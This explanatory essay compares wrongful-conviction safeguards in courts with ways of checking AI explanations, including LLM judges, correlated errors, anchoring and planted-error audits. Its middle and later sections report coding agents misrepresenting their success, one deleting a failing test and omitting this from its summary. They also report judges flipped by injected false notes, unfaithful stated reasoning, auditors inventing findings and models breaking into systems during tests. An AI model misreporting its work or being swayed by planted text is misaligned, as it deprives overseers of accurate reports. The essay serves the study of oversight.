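The American registry of exonerations is far larger than the European one, but registries count only the wrongful convictions that are later overturned, so the difference does not show that inquisitorial trials are safer. Suppose one country wrongly convicts 100 people and later clears 20 of them, while another wrongly convicts 300 and clears 10. The first country would have twice as many exonerations, although it made a third as many mistakes.

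Countries differ greatly in how easily they reopen cases, how long they keep evidence and whether anyone helps prisoners investigate. The Dutch reform of 2012 could increase the number of known wrongful convictions even if Dutch trials became more accurate. Counts of wrongful convictions also leave out wrongful acquittals, so a system could look good by convicting very few people.

### Findley's proposal to combine them

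Findley wants to keep the adversarial system's committed opponents but give them joint control of the investigation. Defendants could choose to have their cases handled by a new Office of Public Advocacy, whose lawyers would alternate between prosecuting and defending. In each case, one lawyer for each side would supervise the continuing police investigation. They would interview witnesses together and have equal access to the evidence and the laboratory.

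Defendants would have to accept that both sides see all the evidence, and that their lawyer works in the same office as the prosecutor. They would keep the right to silence and to confidential conversations with their lawyer. Some earlier proposals for special innocence procedures would have made defendants give up these rights. Findley objects that people detect lies only slightly better than chance, so a nervous innocent person who has to testify may look guilty.

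Parts of the plan already exist in Europe. In Switzerland the defence can see the prosecution's whole file, attend most witness interviews before trial and ask for more investigation. Findley thinks defence lawyers would rarely waste police time, because the prosecution would see the results of every enquiry. But this could also discourage useful tests, because a lawyer who is unsure of a client's innocence may not want to risk a result that helps to convict him.

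Alternating roles may change lawyers less than Findley hopes. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument, and within 40 minutes their predictions were substantially biased towards that side. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that a partisan role also distorts how lawyers interpret evidence. A lawyer who defended someone last month could therefore still become too confident as a prosecutor today. This bias would not defeat Findley's plan, because he wants each lawyer to argue for one side in each case, but it makes the defence lawyer's equal access to evidence more important than the rotation.

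In Hallam's case, the two lawyers could have followed up the taxi driver's call and had the knife handle tested before the trial. But if they joined the investigation only after the police had charged him, they would have been too late to prevent the nudge at the lineup or the nine hours of questioning.

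## What these safeguards suggest for checking AI explanations

Hallam's jurors heard a consistent story and had no way to check it against what had happened at the shop. People who rely on AI systems are often in a similar position. Suppose a company asks an AI system why its sales have fallen, and the system reads thousands of documents and writes a clear two-page explanation. A manager can see that the explanation is coherent but cannot tell whether it is true without repeating much of the work.

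Most research on this problem concerns large language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. People cannot read everything these models produce, so developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade the work of another. Five lessons from the courts apply to both human reviewers and model judges, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

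| Lesson | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement counts only if errors are independent | Tested on AI | Why models share errors |
| Judge the raw material before reading the explanation | Partly tested | Work too large for a reviewer to judge unaided |
| Keep the full record | Partly tested | How much a fuller record improves reviewers' decisions |
| Give reviewers the evidence that hurts the case | Partly tested | Experiments, since the evidence comes from a few reviews of one company |
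| Test reviewers with planted errors | Tested on AI reviewers | Only an analogy for organisations that review AI companies |

### When several models agree

A second fingerprint examiner who has read the first one's report adds little as a check. A second AI model may also add little, even if it hasn't seen the first one's answer, because the two may tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because two good models that both gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

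Shared errors may also distort grading. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another family as 67% correct, although the larger model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The study found a correlation, so it could not establish that similarity caused the higher marks.

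If the average correlation between judges' errors is r, n judges provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

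Using stronger models does not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each answered more than 90% of one set of questions correctly, but their errors were so strongly correlated that together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models on this set (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on another (71% against 68%). Adding different models therefore helps only if they are also reasonably good.

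Checking a claim against a document or database is more like finding a second witness than asking another model is. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a compromise in which only the riskiest approvals from a panel of models are checked against sources.

### Judging the material before the explanation

Experiments on AI judges show why a rule like linear sequential unmasking, which delays information that could bias an examiner, might help.

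*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could run code and inspect files. In one task, an AI system had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge opened the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the work. The researchers then repeated the test with one added sentence containing the false claim that an expert had already found the work incomplete. The judge confirmed the 200 rows again but failed the work.

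False notes like this overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts across four judges and five sets of tasks. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before switching to the one in the note. Another AI model classified the reversals, so the exact share is uncertain. Trial judges made a similar mistake with confessions they knew were coerced.

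An irrelevant number can have a similar effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the instructions described the text as a revision and included a low score, supposedly from an earlier review, that the researchers had chosen at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in those runs. The share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated acceptable fell by 22 percentage points. In a test on business data that people had already labelled, showing the judge model a wrong label turned about 10% of its correct judgments into errors.

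Telling the model to disregard the earlier review did not reduce the shift in scores, although it improved accuracy on the business data. The experiments on warnings to jurors had similar results. Leaving out the earlier score is simpler and works better, because the model can't be influenced by a score it doesn't receive.

An AI system's answer also influences human reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the system's. They did so whether the change made their estimate better or worse, and time pressure strengthened the effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people check facts. Showing them only search results and the evidence the AI system had found helped when the system's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. No other kind of help did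 both. The comparison covered only questions on which the system was not very confident, so it does not show what happens when a system is confident and wrong.

The closest equivalent to unmasking is cognitive forcing, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as making people commit to their own prediction before they see the system's. This suits an X-ray or a short factual claim. The manager with thousands of documents cannot form an independent view of all of them, but could first read a random sample or write down what evidence would count against each likely explanation.

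### Keeping the whole record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text, just as it produces the answer, and the text can leave out whatever changed the answer, even though it can look like a recording of how the model reached it.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by attaching superficial labels to the answers that AI judges were comparing. Labelling an answer "New" made judges more likely to choose it, but their stated reasons did not acknowledge the label. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, similarly found that models often used a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

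A useful record therefore has to include what the system did, such as the files it opened and the changes it made. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI systems wrote software for people. In around 2% of them, the system seriously misrepresented its success. One system reported converting a set of tests to a new format, when it had deleted a test it could not get to work. It mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning but not in its summary for the user. A user who read only the summary was in the same position as jurors who saw only the last twenty minutes of Hallam's interrogation.

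This example also shows that written reasoning is worth keeping even though it is unreliable, because an admission in it can expose a false summary. Finding no admission is little evidence that the summary is true.

These studies show that summaries and stated reasons can mislead, but they do not measure how many more errors a reviewer catches with a complete record. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to measure this. The same AI auditor looks for claims known to be false while the researchers vary the record it receives.

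### Evidence that hurts the case

AI companies now publish reports arguing that their models are safe enough, and outside evaluators review some of these reports. The companies hold most of the evidence, as the police and prosecutors did in Hallam's case.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded from examples withheld from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the overall risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

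Additional evidence can also support a company's conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI might automate research and development. It agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

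An evaluator who sees unfavourable evidence may not be able to publish it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose the removal. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but said in the private version that a doubling was plausible.

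In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell a good investigation from one that is lenient toward the company. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect some technical details, but a reader who sees only the evaluator's verdict has to trust a second explanation that they cannot check.

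These reviews show that private evidence can change an expert's opinion, but they cannot show that the new opinion is more accurate, because nobody knows the true level of risk.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Unlike the inspectors of England's review commission, someone who plants errors knows in advance what a reviewer should find.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. This gives the disclosure lesson some experimental support, since a reviewer may read carefully and still not notice what someone has left out.

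The combined score of 93 is consistent with the finding that panels of models add little. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, while a voting panel needs most of its members to be right. Accepting every error that any system reports would also mean accepting all their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

False alarms can make a checker nearly useless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, and a checker flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It will flag 35 wrong explanations and 95 correct ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be mistaken. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) found a worse problem in a model that had more documents to check than it could handle. The researchers asked it to find absurd statements they had planted, and it invented some of its own.

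A good audit therefore also includes work with no planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four versions of each scientific paper, one clean and three with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. *To Err Is Human* (2025) combines 90 planted mistakes with human checks of the problems that an AI checker reported in 60 published papers. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a system that scores 71% on them may catch more or less than 71% of real mistakes.

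Planted errors remain only an analogy for the organisations that review AI companies. A company and an evaluator could agree that the company will hide a few invented records of bad behaviour among the real ones, much as Houston's crime laboratory slips mock cases into its examiners' work. The share that the evaluator found would be better evidence of the review's quality than a description of its methods.

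### Where the analogy with courts fails

Researchers can test an AI model repeatedly from the same starting point, so Kapetanovic and colleagues could request 192,000 judgments and measure the effect of a few added lines. A court cannot do this with a witness, because the first test changes the witness's memory. Nobody can find out, for example, what Hallam's witness would have said without the detective's nudge.

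Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether its answer is unstable, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Even retraining the model may not help much. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one model that differed only in their random starting point, and the copies' errors were more strongly correlated than those of different models usually were.

An AI reviewer's error rate is also much easier to measure than a jury's, because researchers can test AI systems on questions with known answers, while courts rarely learn who was really guilty. But people most need help with questions nobody can answer yet, and a reviewer that does well on checkable questions may do worse on those.

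The greatest disadvantage in checking AI explanations is volume. England's commission receives fewer than 2,000 applications a year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that contained a further incident, which staff found only after they began assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged.

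Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 80 years of full-time work, so using an AI reviewer was reasonable. But Claude was checking the work of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots. People could check a random sample of its decisions. If they found no mistakes in 3,000, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.1%, which would still allow for up to about 9,200 mistakes in total.
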